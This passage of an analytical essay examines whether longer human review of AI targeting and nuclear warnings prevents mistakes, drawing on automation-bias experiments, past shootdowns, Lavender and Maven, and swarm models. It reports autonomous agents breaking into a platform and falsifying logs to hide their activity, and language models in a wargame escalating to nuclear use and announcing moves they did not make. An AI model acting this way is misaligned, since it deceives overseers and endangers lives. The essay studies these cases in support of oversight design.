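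Under his plan, an unsure president could order a response that would begin a few hours later. The president would cancel the order if no warheads landed, and could change it after learning more about the attack. If warheads landed and killed the president, the submarines, bombers and any surviving ICBMs would still carry out the order, so a rival could not expect to escape retaliation by killing the president or creating confusion.

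In the model, this lowers *L*, because a response is assured, and makes *F* much smaller, because the president can cancel the order. But the default is dangerous, because the plan works like a veto period and the order is carried out unless someone cancels it. A false alarm would cause a war if the president gave the delayed order and then died or lost contact with the forces, and no successor could cancel it. Winnefeld considered that combination extremely unlikely. Falcone and colleagues, who support the plan, admit that an attacker might try to arrange it by faking a warning on several systems and then cutting communications. They reply that after a false alarm many other ways of sending a message would still work.

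Winnefeld would have kept the option of immediate launch for a president who was certain. Falcone and colleagues consider this dangerous because the option itself puts pressure on the president to use it.

### What AI could do to decision time

Software could give the president more time by speeding up the steps before the briefing. If it cut detection and reporting from nine minutes to five, the president would have eleven minutes to deliberate instead of seven, provided that nobody moved the deadline earlier. Software might help more by detecting unusual activity at a rival's bases days before an attack. Chambers and colleagues favour such early warnings. They accept that analysts could read too much into them, but expect little harm because the warnings would lead only to planning. That is probably too optimistic if the planning becomes visible, because the rival may react to a precaution,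 as Phua argued about crises around Taiwan.

The same technology could also leave less time to decide. If AI helped a rival find submarines at sea, a president could no longer count on them to survive. *L* would rise, and so would the pressure to launch early.

Warning software has almost no real data to learn from. Missile launches are infrequent and no one has ever carried out a nuclear missile attack, so developers have to train the software partly on simulations. Falcone and colleagues warn that a system trained too closely on Russian and Chinese missiles could misjudge a new North Korean one. Warning software would also be right nearly every day just by reporting no attack. Its operators could come to trust it because of that record, although the record would be little evidence of how reliable the software would be when it did report an attack. If the software also hid the raw data,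 an officer in Petrov's position would have fewer grounds to doubt an alarm.

How cautious the software should be depends on its job. According to Hayes, commanders near a battlefield accept more false reports in exchange for speed, because short-range missiles arrive so soon and a false report mostly sends people to shelter. Warnings of an attack on the United States, however, have to be unambiguous. The same satellites supply data for both kinds of warning, so a program that worked well for troops in the field could be dangerous if used to detect an attack on the United States.

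Scharre has suggested using AI to argue that an alarm is false. During Petrov's false alarm, such a system could have listed his reasons for doubt within seconds, and perhaps checked whether sunlight on clouds could explain the signal. An American president could hear the case for doubt even if no adviser had joined the call, and nobody would have to risk looking weak by making that case.

But a system that always argues that an alarm is false would do so during a real attack too. To be useful, its arguments would have to be noticeably less convincing when the attack was real, and its designers could test this only in exercises. The system would also add no new evidence. If someone had fed false data to both the satellites and the radars, its arguments would rest on the same false data everyone else was using.

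### Promises to keep humans in control

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a broader promise in 2022, to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions.

The difference in wording could matter because the Lima statement would allow a warning system that ran without people and then alerted the president, since a person would still decide. The 2022 promise seems to require people in the warning process too, which is where Petrov worked. Both promises would rule out a nuclear flash war in which machines launched weapons on their own, but a president could still act on a machine's mistake under either one.

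Several nuclear-armed states had made no such declaration by 2025, and the existing declarations were still political promises without a treaty in 2026. Biden left office two months after the Lima meeting, and the statement did not legally bind his successor.

None of these promises sets a minimum time for the decision, so a president could keep all of them and still approve a launch ten seconds after a computer recommended it. A minimum would be hard to add without settling the older dispute. Since Blair's timeline leaves seven minutes for deliberation, a compulsory ten-minute pause would stop a president from launching all the ICBMs before the first warheads landed. Governments that have refused to take their missiles off alert would probably refuse the pause for the same reasons.

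## Does more time make human review better?

A pause before an attack prevents a mistake only if someone notices the mistake before the pause ends. The chance of this is *q* in the earlier test, and supporters of longer reviews assume that it rises with time. Accidents and experiments suggest that it can, but mostly when the reviewer learns something new during the pause, as Petrov did when he called the ground radar stations.

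### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, blame a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. The units habitually relied on the automatic settings, which made such errors harder to stop.

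The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like the battery's own. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, they had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they fired.

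The inquiry thought that a delay would probably have saved the aircraft. As the Tornado flew on, its path would have looked less like a missile's, and the computer would probably have reclassified it. The radar was still collecting data, so a delay could have helped with hardly any further thought from the crew.

They could not know this, and if the object had been a missile, waiting might have killed them. They were also short of communications equipment, so they had a poorer view of the surrounding airspace than they should have. With a good link to another unit, they could have asked about the object within the minute they had.

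A compulsory pause before approval would not have helped in the second accident, because nobody meant to approve a shot. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to stand ready in case the crew needed them, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired. The crew needed a check before they readied the launchers in that mode.

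### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down about seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people on board.

The US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's captain, Will Rogers, had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. That is 44 times the five-second minimum that Viteznik proposes, although the gunboats took up much of Rogers's attention.

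Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, treat the case as a warning against ignoring machines. They write that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The ship's own recordings showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but the crew told Rogers it was descending towards them.

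Rogers held his fire while the ship broadcast warnings. The airliner did not respond and kept coming closer, so the extra minutes strengthened the mistaken belief that it was hostile. Two altitude readings ten seconds apart would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. The captain of a nearby American frigate, the *Sides*, had judged that it was not a threat, so a short call to him might also have raised doubts. Rogers had time for either check, but nobody was assigned to make one.

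The crew that shot down the Tornado did so because it trusted incorrect computer output, while the crew that shot down the airliner did so because it disregarded output that was correct. Telling crews to be more sceptical of machines would have helped only the Tornado. Checking the conclusion against the raw data could have saved both aircraft.

Sometimes it is safest for people not to intervene. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because correcting the flight computer makes a crash more likely. Kahn argues that simply putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security.

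### When there is nothing left to check

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) best illustrates how little unlimited time can help human review. It reports two simulations of drone warfare, with 135 and 423 participants. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight photographs for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol and had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian.

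After participants answered, a robot gave its opinion. They could then change their answers before deciding whether to fire a missile. The participants did not know that the robot's opinions were random.

When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answers 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. Their accuracy in these cases fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second. They could look at the last photograph for as long as they liked, but the symbol was no longer visible, so with more time they could only go over the same brief memory. Giving their own answer before hearing the robot's did not prevent the drop in accuracy either.

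The participants had some reason to defer to the robot. Those who did had been only about half sure of their first answers. In the second experiment, participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and nobody told them during the simulation who had been right, so they had no way to find out otherwise. Holbrook and colleagues did not compare short and long deliberation, so nobody knows how much worse the participants would have done in a hurry. They also say that their task does not resemble real military procedures.

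Higher stakes may not make reviewers much more accurate, even when they take longer. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025), 52 people looked for an invented bone disease in 40 pictures of computer-generated creatures, first alone and then with software that was right about 28 of them. Some read that the disease was life-threatening and that they could lose a larger bonus by doing badly. When using the software, this group took longer than the others, followed wrong advice more often, and was no more accurate overall.

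In the group with less at stake, people who took longer were more likely to stick to their own judgement, whether it was right or wrong. With more at stake, the longer a decision took, the more likely people were to accept wrong advice. Johnson measured decision times but did not assign them, so difficult pictures may have caused both the long decisions and the mistakes.

An officer given more time to review a target may spend some of it reading the software's explanation for choosing that target instead of examining the target itself. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people relied on AI predictions more when these came with written explanations, largely because they accepted more of the wrong predictions. The most persuasive explanations made people much slower but no more accurate.

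People don't defer to machines on every question. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on ethical decisions in the military, participants often distrusted a robot's moral reasoning even when they agreed with its conclusion. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." An officer could therefore be too quick to believe a machine's report that a truck carries a launcher and still think hard about whether to attack the truck.

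### Thinking before the advice arrives

Advice can act as an anchor. People start from it and usually adjust too little. Adjusting takes effort, so someone in a hurry may stop too soon. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) tests more time as a remedy in two experiments. In the first, more time reduced the influence of an AI's advice. In the second, people got extra time for cases where the AI was unsure, along with an explanation of why, and they did better on the ones where it was also wrong.

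This is some of the best evidence that time itself helps, since the researchers set how much time people had. But *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on AI advice in medical emergencies, describes an earlier finding that points the other way. With more time to decide, people were more likely to abandon their first decision and accept the AI's. Both results could be true if extra time makes people more willing to change their minds, which helps or hurts depending on whether the person or the AI was right at first.

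Extra time may help more if reviewers have it before they see the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment in which 199 people looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion at once. Others had to answer first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

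When the AI's advice about the ingredient was wrong, people who saw it at once followed it 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent in the three designs that encouraged people to think first. The share of correct answers to these questions rose from 8 to 27 per cent with those designs, but people with no AI got 49 per cent right.

Accuracy across all the questions hardly changed (57 per cent against 56). Since people did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right, presumably because they rejected some good advice. An army would have to expect a similar result from a design that makes officers more independent. The officers would spare some people the software had wrongly marked, but also let some real launchers go.

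Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three designs, so their experiment doesn't show that the 30-second wait itself helped. The wait also differed from Viteznik's pause. Participants could study the meal before the AI had influenced them, whereas her five seconds begin when the machine makes its recommendation. A closer copy of the experiment's design would show the officer the live video first and the software's classification some seconds later.

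Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that protected them best. If officers feel the same, they will probably push to remove the delay, and a commander who wants to keep it may have to make it mandatory.

Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, suggests a milder version in *The Triage Trap*. The software would show its recommendation at once but hide its confidence score until the analyst had recorded a judgement. Whoever authorised the strike would also have to give a one-sentence reason. Most of the anchoring effect would remain because the analyst would still see the recommendation, and Holbrook's results show that committing to a judgement first may not be enough. Talbert argues more convincingly that people will tend to approve a target if approving it takes one click and questioning it takes five.

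### Trained people and short deadlines

Most of these participants had no training for the task. Horowitz and Kahn gave a more military task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, who had to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to identify it as their own side's or the enemy's. They then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to switch to its answer, at 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those who knew least and 16 per cent for those who knew most.

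Each person did five easier rounds and then five harder ones, and people changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. They may have had less time in those rounds (the limits were ten and seven seconds), but the pictures also hid more of the aircraft, so it is impossible to tell how much of the increase was due to time.

In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for members of the public. The cadets also paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested, switching their answers nearly twice as often when told it had been tested extensively.

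Training may explain the difference, but the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, about the same as guessing. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this and the difference remained, but they could not separate the effect of training from everything else that distinguishes people who go to West Point.

They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make distrust a far bigger problem than overtrust. That figure is probably too high. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions included AI advice, so counting every easier round with advice would give about 524 trials. They count 516, so their total seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right, saw the AI agree and kept the same answer would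 then count as having rejected good advice.

The most direct test of time pressure on experts comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images. AI advice improved their results overall, but in 7 per cent of cases wrong advice led them to overturn a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, but it seemed to make the experts rely more on the wrong advice, so that their estimates got worse.

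This matters more for some military judgements than for others. An estimate of how many civilians are in a building can be slightly or badly wrong, and rushing an officer might make the error larger. Approving a strike is a yes-or-no decision, so the frequency of mistakes matters most, and time pressure did not change that frequency in this small experiment.

More accurate software could make human review harder. A literature review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 200 correct recommendations in a row will probably check the next one less carefully, however long she has to review it.

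### Lavender and Maven

The evidence from recent wars is mostly testimony. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) summarises reports on Gaza by +972 Magazine and Local Call, which relied on unnamed Israeli sources. The well-known figure of 20 seconds per target comes from one of these sources, who said the check was mainly to confirm that the person Lavender had marked was a man. Another compared the work to a factory and said superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced.

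The Israeli military denied the main claims in 2024. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong. Citing the *Washington Post*, they say the results reflected how much confidence commanders required before an attack.

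American forces use the Maven Smart System, which combines computer vision with other data to find targets. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, an army corps of 20 people using the system matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. During the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short period.

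| Claim | Basis | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Israel had a system called Lavender | Unnamed sources; the military acknowledges a database | Established, but its role is disputed |
| Officers spent about 20 seconds on each target | One unnamed source | Alleged; the military and Kahn and colleagues dispute such accounts |
| About 10 per cent of Lavender's choices were errors | The +972 reports, according to Amoroso and colleagues | Alleged |
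| American forces used Maven extensively against Iran | Press reporting cited by Kahn and colleagues | Reported |
| How long American commanders spent approving each target | No figure in these accounts | Unknown |

Maven's speed does not show whether anyone reviewed targets carelessly. Commanders could have used some of the time it saved to check targets, or they could have used it to approve many more with hardly any checking.

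If Kahn and colleagues are right about Lavender, longer reviews would address only part of the problem. Suppose (with invented numbers) that software marks 1,000 people at a high confidence threshold, 95 per cent of them correctly, and 5,000 at a lower threshold, 80 per cent of them correctly. A commander who lowers the threshold then raises the number of people wrongly marked from 50 to 1,000. Reviewers would have to catch 95 per cent of those errors to get back to 50, and raising the threshold again would be easier.

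Amoroso and colleagues distinguish between situations where time is inherently short, such as after a nuclear warning, and those where commanders make it short by demanding output. Giving officers more time would relieve the pressure in the second case only if the demands changed too. Whether officers have 20 seconds or ten minutes, they also have a reason to approve what the software recommends, because they can expect personal blame if they override it and are wrong, but can blame the software if they accept bad advice.

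Amoroso and colleagues doubt that AI can do much about the inherent kind, because someone has to check its output. In the previous section's nuclear example, faster detection and reporting gave the president four more minutes. If advisers then need four minutes to find out why the software raised the alarm, the president has gained no time.

### What 1,000 proper reviews would cost

When commanders can choose the pace, careful review depends mainly on having enough reviewers. One person spending 20 seconds on each of 1,000 targets would need 5.6 hours. At ten minutes per target, the review would take one person 167 hours, or a team of twenty 8.3 hours.

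| Review of 1,000 targets | Total work | Time for twenty reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds each | 5.6 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10 minutes each | 167 hours | 8.3 hours |
| 10 minutes each by two people separately | 333 hours | 16.7 hours |
| 20 seconds each, then 10 minutes for 170 doubtful ones | 34 hours | 1.7 hours |

Outside an intense battle, a headquarters can usually avoid the backlog that the Army War College professors predict. According to the +972 reports, automation raised Israel's output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Even at that rate, ten-minute reviews would take less than 17 hours of work a day, which three people could do.

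Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 targets are mistakes, the rate alleged for Lavender. Ten-minute reviews take 161 hours more than 20-second ones. If the longer reviews prevent 50 more attacks on the wrong person, preventing each one takes 3.2 hours of one person's time. If they prevent only five more, each takes 32 hours, which is still less than a week's work.

The labour is therefore a small burden if the targets can wait and the reviewers catch even a few more errors. Rejecting sound targets may do more harm. If careful reviewers also rejected a fifth of the 900 sound targets, the army would give up 180 justified attacks, and some of the enemies it spared might go on to kill people.

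The last row of the table shows the effect of reserving long reviews for doubtful targets. Suppose a second source, such as intercepted radio traffic, casts doubt on 80 of the 100 mistaken targets and 90 of the 900 sound ones. Reviewers then spend ten minutes on each of those 170 targets and 20 seconds on each of the others. This takes about a fifth of the time needed to give every target a long review, but 20 of the mistaken targets get only a brief look.

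The benefit of checking a second source depends on whether it is independent of the first. If the software misidentified the man using data from a phone, radio intercepts from the same phone will repeat the mistake. Reviewing the same video has a similar weakness, although a person may notice something the software missed.

Talbert describes a training exercise in which an AI system monitoring a hotel's cameras missed a man who left by a side exit with his head lowered. The system also moved that camera's pictures down its list. When a different sensor later suggested that the man had gone, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised him by his uneven walk. The analyst needed time to do this, but might never have looked at that camera again without the other sensor.

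Even a long review cannot bring back options that the software has already discarded, which is the triage trap described earlier. Talbert therefore wants doctrine to require that systems show competing explanations and their own uncertainty, which would give reviewers something to examine in the extra time.

### A study that could settle the question

None of these experiments shows how many more mistakes trained officers catch in ten minutes than in 20 seconds. The driving studies behind Viteznik's five seconds don't show it either. An army could find out during its own exercises by planting mistakes among the targets.

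The researchers would need officers who do this work, and would have to set the review time themselves, because officers who choose to take longer may have harder cases. Each officer would review every target for the same length of time, either five seconds, 20 seconds or ten minutes. Half the officers would see only the pictures that the software had used. The others would also get live video and a report from an independent sensor. For each of the six groups, the researchers would count how many mistaken targets the officers stopped and how many valid ones they rejected.

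Suppose that officers in one group stop 30 per cent of the mistakes, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 40 per cent in another. A standard calculation, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, calls for about 350 planted mistakes in each group. If each officer sees ten and one officer's decisions tend to resemble each other (a correlation of 0.1), the number grows:

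350 × (1 + 9 × 0.1) ≈ 670

That means 67 officers in each group, or about 400 in all. The study would be large, though it would use only a small fraction of an army. The long reviews would be hard to run. If one target in ten is a mistake, an officer must review 100 targets to see ten mistakes, which takes almost 17 hours at ten minutes each. Planting more mistakes would shorten the exercise but would also make the officers more suspicious than they would be at work.

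If officers who saw only the software's pictures caught more mistakes with more time, and did not reject many more sound targets, Congress would have good evidence for requiring a minimum number of seconds. If they improved only with the live video and the second sensor, a law should require those first, and the pause should last as long as it takes to use them. If ten minutes did no better than 20 seconds with or without these extra sources, the army should spend the reviewers' hours on testing the software instead. A second round could add a visible backlog and a superior asking for more targets, to test how much of the benefit would remain in a real headquarters.

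## Would a pause lose battles, and would rivals keep to one?

Even if officers catch more mistakes with more time, a military will reject a pause if it expects to lose battles because of it. It will also hesitate to accept a pause that a rival could secretly drop. The first worry is about the expected loss from waiting (*r* × *L* in the earlier test), which varies greatly between kinds of combat.

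### Where seconds decide a fight

The times in this table are rough judgements, drawn partly from the earlier examples.

| Kind of combat | What sets the deadline | Time available | Likely cost of a one-minute pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close missile defence | The incoming missile | Under a second to about a minute | The missile hits |
| Defence of a computer network | How fast the intruder spreads | Milliseconds to hours | Many more infected machines |
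| Attack on a computer network | Usually the attacker's own schedule | Days or weeks | Small |
| Small drones, as in Ukraine | Radio link, battery and the target's movement | Seconds to minutes | High near the target, small earlier in the flight |
| Deliberate strike | Usually the attacker | Minutes to days | Small, unless the target is about to fire or leave |
| Ground offensive | How fast troops, vehicles and fuel can move | Hours to days | Small for the plan, high for troops under fire |

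In the Harvard International Review interview *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre gives only two compelling reasons to take a person out of the loop entirely: speed and unreliable communications. Neither reason applies to most deliberate strikes.

In computer networks, how much harm a pause does depends on whether the operator is defending or attacking. Suppose an intruder's program doubles the number of infected machines every ten seconds. A defender who waits five seconds before cutting the connections will have 1.4 times as many machines to clean, and one who waits a minute will have 64 times as many. Defenders can usually reconnect a machine they cut off by mistake, so a compulsory pause would do them more harm than good. The case for a pause is stronger for attackers, because they can usually choose when to start and an attacker's program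 may spread to networks that nobody meant to hit.

A pause before a program enters someone else's network would therefore do little harm, but the program must not be able to skip it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Software that can falsify a log might also falsify an approval to proceed, so a separate system that the agents cannot change would have to enforce the pause.

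### Drones and ground offensives

Scharre said in his interview with 80,000 Hours that people still remotely control most of the tens of thousands of drones in Ukraine, and that the drones do not really work together. Ukraine is the obvious place to look for evidence that human decisions are too slow for drone combat, but a pilot who has followed a truck through the drone's camera for two minutes has already had time to think about whether to strike it.

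Jamming can shorten that time. Suppose a pilot first sees a vehicle from 500 metres away and the drone flies at 25 metres a second. With a good link, she has 20 seconds before impact. If jamming cuts the link 300 metres from the target and the drone can finish the attack alone, she must decide in the first 200 metres:

(500 m − 300 m) ÷ 25 m/s = 8 seconds

A five-second pause would still fit. To wait for a minute, the drone would have to circle, which drains its battery and gives the enemy longer to shoot it down.

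Pauses would be a greater disadvantage in a battle between swarms. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, developed a simple model of such battles during the First World War. If every machine can fire at any enemy machine, a side's fighting strength is its rate of effective fire multiplied by the square of its numbers. Suppose each drone on both sides can fire every five seconds, and one side adds a pause before every shot.

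| Pause before each shot | Time between shots | Drones needed to match 100 enemy drones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 seconds | 100 |
| 5 seconds | 10 seconds | 141 |
| 1 minute | 65 seconds | 361 |

A rich country might accept the second row and buy 41 more drones, but few countries would accept the third. A commander could avoid both by approving the whole battle once, but she would have no say over individual targets. The model also assumes that the pause does not make shots more accurate. If it stopped the swarm from wasting shots on decoys, the side that paused would need fewer extra drones.

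A ground offensive moves only as fast as its trucks, so Scharre expects even a very fast invasion to take days. Suppose a headquarters approves 200 planned strikes a day on bridges and supply dumps, with a one-minute pause before each. If five officers split the approvals evenly, each would spend 40 minutes a day waiting, and the tanks would keep moving during the pauses.

An offensive contains hundreds of small fights. When a machine gun pins down a platoon, soldiers can die during every minute they wait for a drone to attack the gun. A sensible rule on pauses would exempt strikes that support troops under fire, although a headquarters in a hurry might then describe most of its strikes that way.

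Scharre also told 80,000 Hours that in most military revolutions, getting a technology first matters less than working out how to use it, as with the tank and the aeroplane. That counts against the idea that a few seconds per strike will decide wars. But the best way to use drone swarms may still involve very few people.

Pauses can also cause problems between allies if only some of them wait. In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) describes a hypothetical exercise in which two allied teams receive the same surveillance but use different settings, so one fires as soon as the software recommends it while the other waits for human review. The teams lose part of the time available for the strike, watch the same ground twice and waste fuel. Kreps reports that NATO officials have acknowledged that members already apply different confidence thresholds and operating rules.

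The damage in Kreps's example comes from the mismatch, so a pause that all the allies observed would avoid it. She instead proposes common thresholds. Forces could act at once on high-confidence identifications, but medium-confidence ones would need human review and low-confidence ones would need more intelligence. This would concentrate human effort on the identifications the software rates as less certain. It would not protect against high-confidence errors, which a common pause would at least give someone a chance to notice.

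### Deadlines in a simulated nuclear crisis

Most warnings about machines and escalation rest on argument or analogy. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) instead reports an unusual experiment in which large language models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of different models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

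On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the options, but the models saw only the descriptions, not the scores. A return to the starting position scored 0, nuclear threats and posturing began at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450, and threats of strategic nuclear strikes at 850. Full strategic nuclear war scored 1,000.

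The scenario set an explicit deadline in twelve of the 21 games. The win counts below exclude games that models played against themselves.

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's wins | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2's wins | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini's wins | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| Median of GPT-5.2's highest score in each game | 175 | 900 |
| GPT-5.2's use of tactical nuclear weapons or worse | 17 per cent of games | Every game |

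GPT-5.2 changed most under a deadline. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then chose an expanded nuclear campaign on the nineteenth, when it was close to defeat. It described the campaign as "controlled". Claude's median peak was about 850 both with and without a deadline, so a deadline does not push every model to escalate further.

Payne's deadlines fixed the turn on which the game would end. They did not shorten the time for any single decision, and the models went through the same steps on every turn in both conditions, so these figures do not show whether short decision times cause escalation. A model that was losing near the end had little to gain from restraint, because it would have no later turn in which to recover.

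The result is therefore more relevant to ultimatums and shrinking opportunities to act than to a five-second review. A leader who believes that defeat becomes final at noon may attack at 11.59 even after a long and careful discussion. Removing the deadline would restrain her more than the discussion would. The same applies to a president who expects to lose silo-based missiles at a known minute.

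Payne also acknowledges that he built the deadlines into the scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of other differences between the stories. GPT-5.2 faced Claude, the strongest player in games without deadlines, in three of its four open-ended games against other models, but in only three of its eight games with deadlines. Easier opponents do not explain the whole change, since GPT-5.2 went from three losses to three wins against Claude, but those six games are very few.

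More thought did not reliably produce restraint either. During one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 wrote that "existential framing and time pressure risk biasing assessments toward worst-case interpretations". Six turns later it chose the nuclear campaign. Claude once wrote that it might be giving too little weight to the risks of escalation, but escalated to a strategic nuclear threat in the same turn. If people behave similarly, a reminder on a screen during a pause will achieve little unless it changes what they can do.

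### What a game leaves out

The models were poor stand-ins for real leaders, at least in how readily they escalated. Depending on the model, they used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 to 86 per cent of their games, which Payne calls remarkably high by historical standards. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available, even when it was losing badly. Payne cites an earlier study in which Lamparth and colleagues found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

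No one in the game had a family to lose, an adviser who might resign or voters to answer to. Human wargames restore some of that experience, but the players still know that everyone will go home afterwards. A game can reveal a route to war that planners had missed, but it cannot show how likely real leaders are to take that route, because its designers chose the scenario, the options and the rewards.

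Payne's results are more directly relevant to the use of language models as advisers. A defence ministry that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended scenarios would have judged it restrained, even passive. Payne concludes that safety tests should vary the time frame as well as the scenario and the opponent.

The game also included random accidents, in which the simulation replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only that model. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of the games. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme action it had chosen. A pause before the decision would not have prevented either accident, because the error came afterwards.

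### A delay that nobody else can see

If two rivals agree that their weapons will wait before attacking, the pause may be a single number in a software settings file. A technician can change that number from five to zero without changing how the weapon looks from outside, so an inspector who checks the setting in the morning can't be sure it is still in place that afternoon.

War would make inspection even harder, because armies rewrite their software as they fight. Kreps describes Delta, a Ukrainian system that combines data from drones, satellites and other sensors. Its developers sent improvements to units in combat within days. An agreement could require inspectors to approve every new version, but that would stop an army from repairing its software quickly. Without that requirement, the agreement would soon cover only obsolete versions.

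Inspection can also expose a weapon's weaknesses. An enemy who knows the length of a ship's pause can work out how many missiles to fire, as in the earlier salvo example. If he can read the program, he may also find a flaw that lets him blind the radar. A navy therefore has most reason to refuse the access that would best reassure a rival.

A digital fingerprint could solve part of the problem. It is a short code calculated from a whole program, and changing even one character of the program changes the code. Inspectors could compare fingerprints without reading the software. But they would have to trust the device that calculated the code, and a match would show only that the weapon had the approved program when they checked it. The owner could load another version afterward.

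The payoffs in the earlier two-player game give a rough idea of how good detection would have to be. With *a* at 0.5, each state gets 3 if both stay slow, 3.5 if it alone goes fast, and 1.5 if both do. Let *d* be the chance that the rival discovers a secret removal of the pause in time to follow. Cheating then pays, on average:

3.5 × (1 − *d*) + 1.5 × *d* = 3.5 − 2*d*

This is less than 3 only if *d* is above 25 per cent. Detection need not be perfect, but the chance of detecting a number hidden in a settings file might be close to zero.

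Some states may not want a visible pause. Payne cites experimental work by Michael Horowitz and others suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. A government that relies on frightening its rival could see proof of human deliberation as a weakness.

### Restraint that needs no partner

A military can still pause where haste is unwise, even if its rival does not. If an officer waits a minute before striking a parked truck, the loss she risks depends on the truck and its crew, and hardly at all on whether enemy officers wait too. She therefore doesn't need to inspect the enemy's software to check that it also pauses. Enemy officers, in turn, gain little from knowing about her pause if they don't know she has seen the truck.

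This covers a large part of the problem, because many of the attacks most likely to kill the wrong people are deliberate strikes. It fails where a rival's speed makes waiting more dangerous, as in combat between swarms. It may also fail politically, because a commander who loses a launcher during a pause will have to explain the loss, while nobody may ever notice a mistaken attack that a pause prevented.

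Records could make that comparison fairer. Kreps wants every AI-assisted recommendation to include the time, the model version, the threshold used and the supporting evidence, so that commanders and investigators can reconstruct a decision. To check a pause, the log should also record when the officer opened the evidence, what she opened and when she approved the attack. That would expose an officer who approved 36 targets in three minutes, but it could not show whether she thought about any of them.

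Kreps points out that commanders need records to diagnose mistakes and improve their tactics, so an army has its own reasons to keep such logs. But a rival has no reason to trust a log that its owner can edit. A government could lodge a digital fingerprint of each day's log with a neutral body and keep the log itself secret. If a drone later sank a patrol boat by mistake, the government could release that day's log, and the fingerprint would show that nobody had altered it since lodging the fingerprint. Someone could still falsify the log before then.

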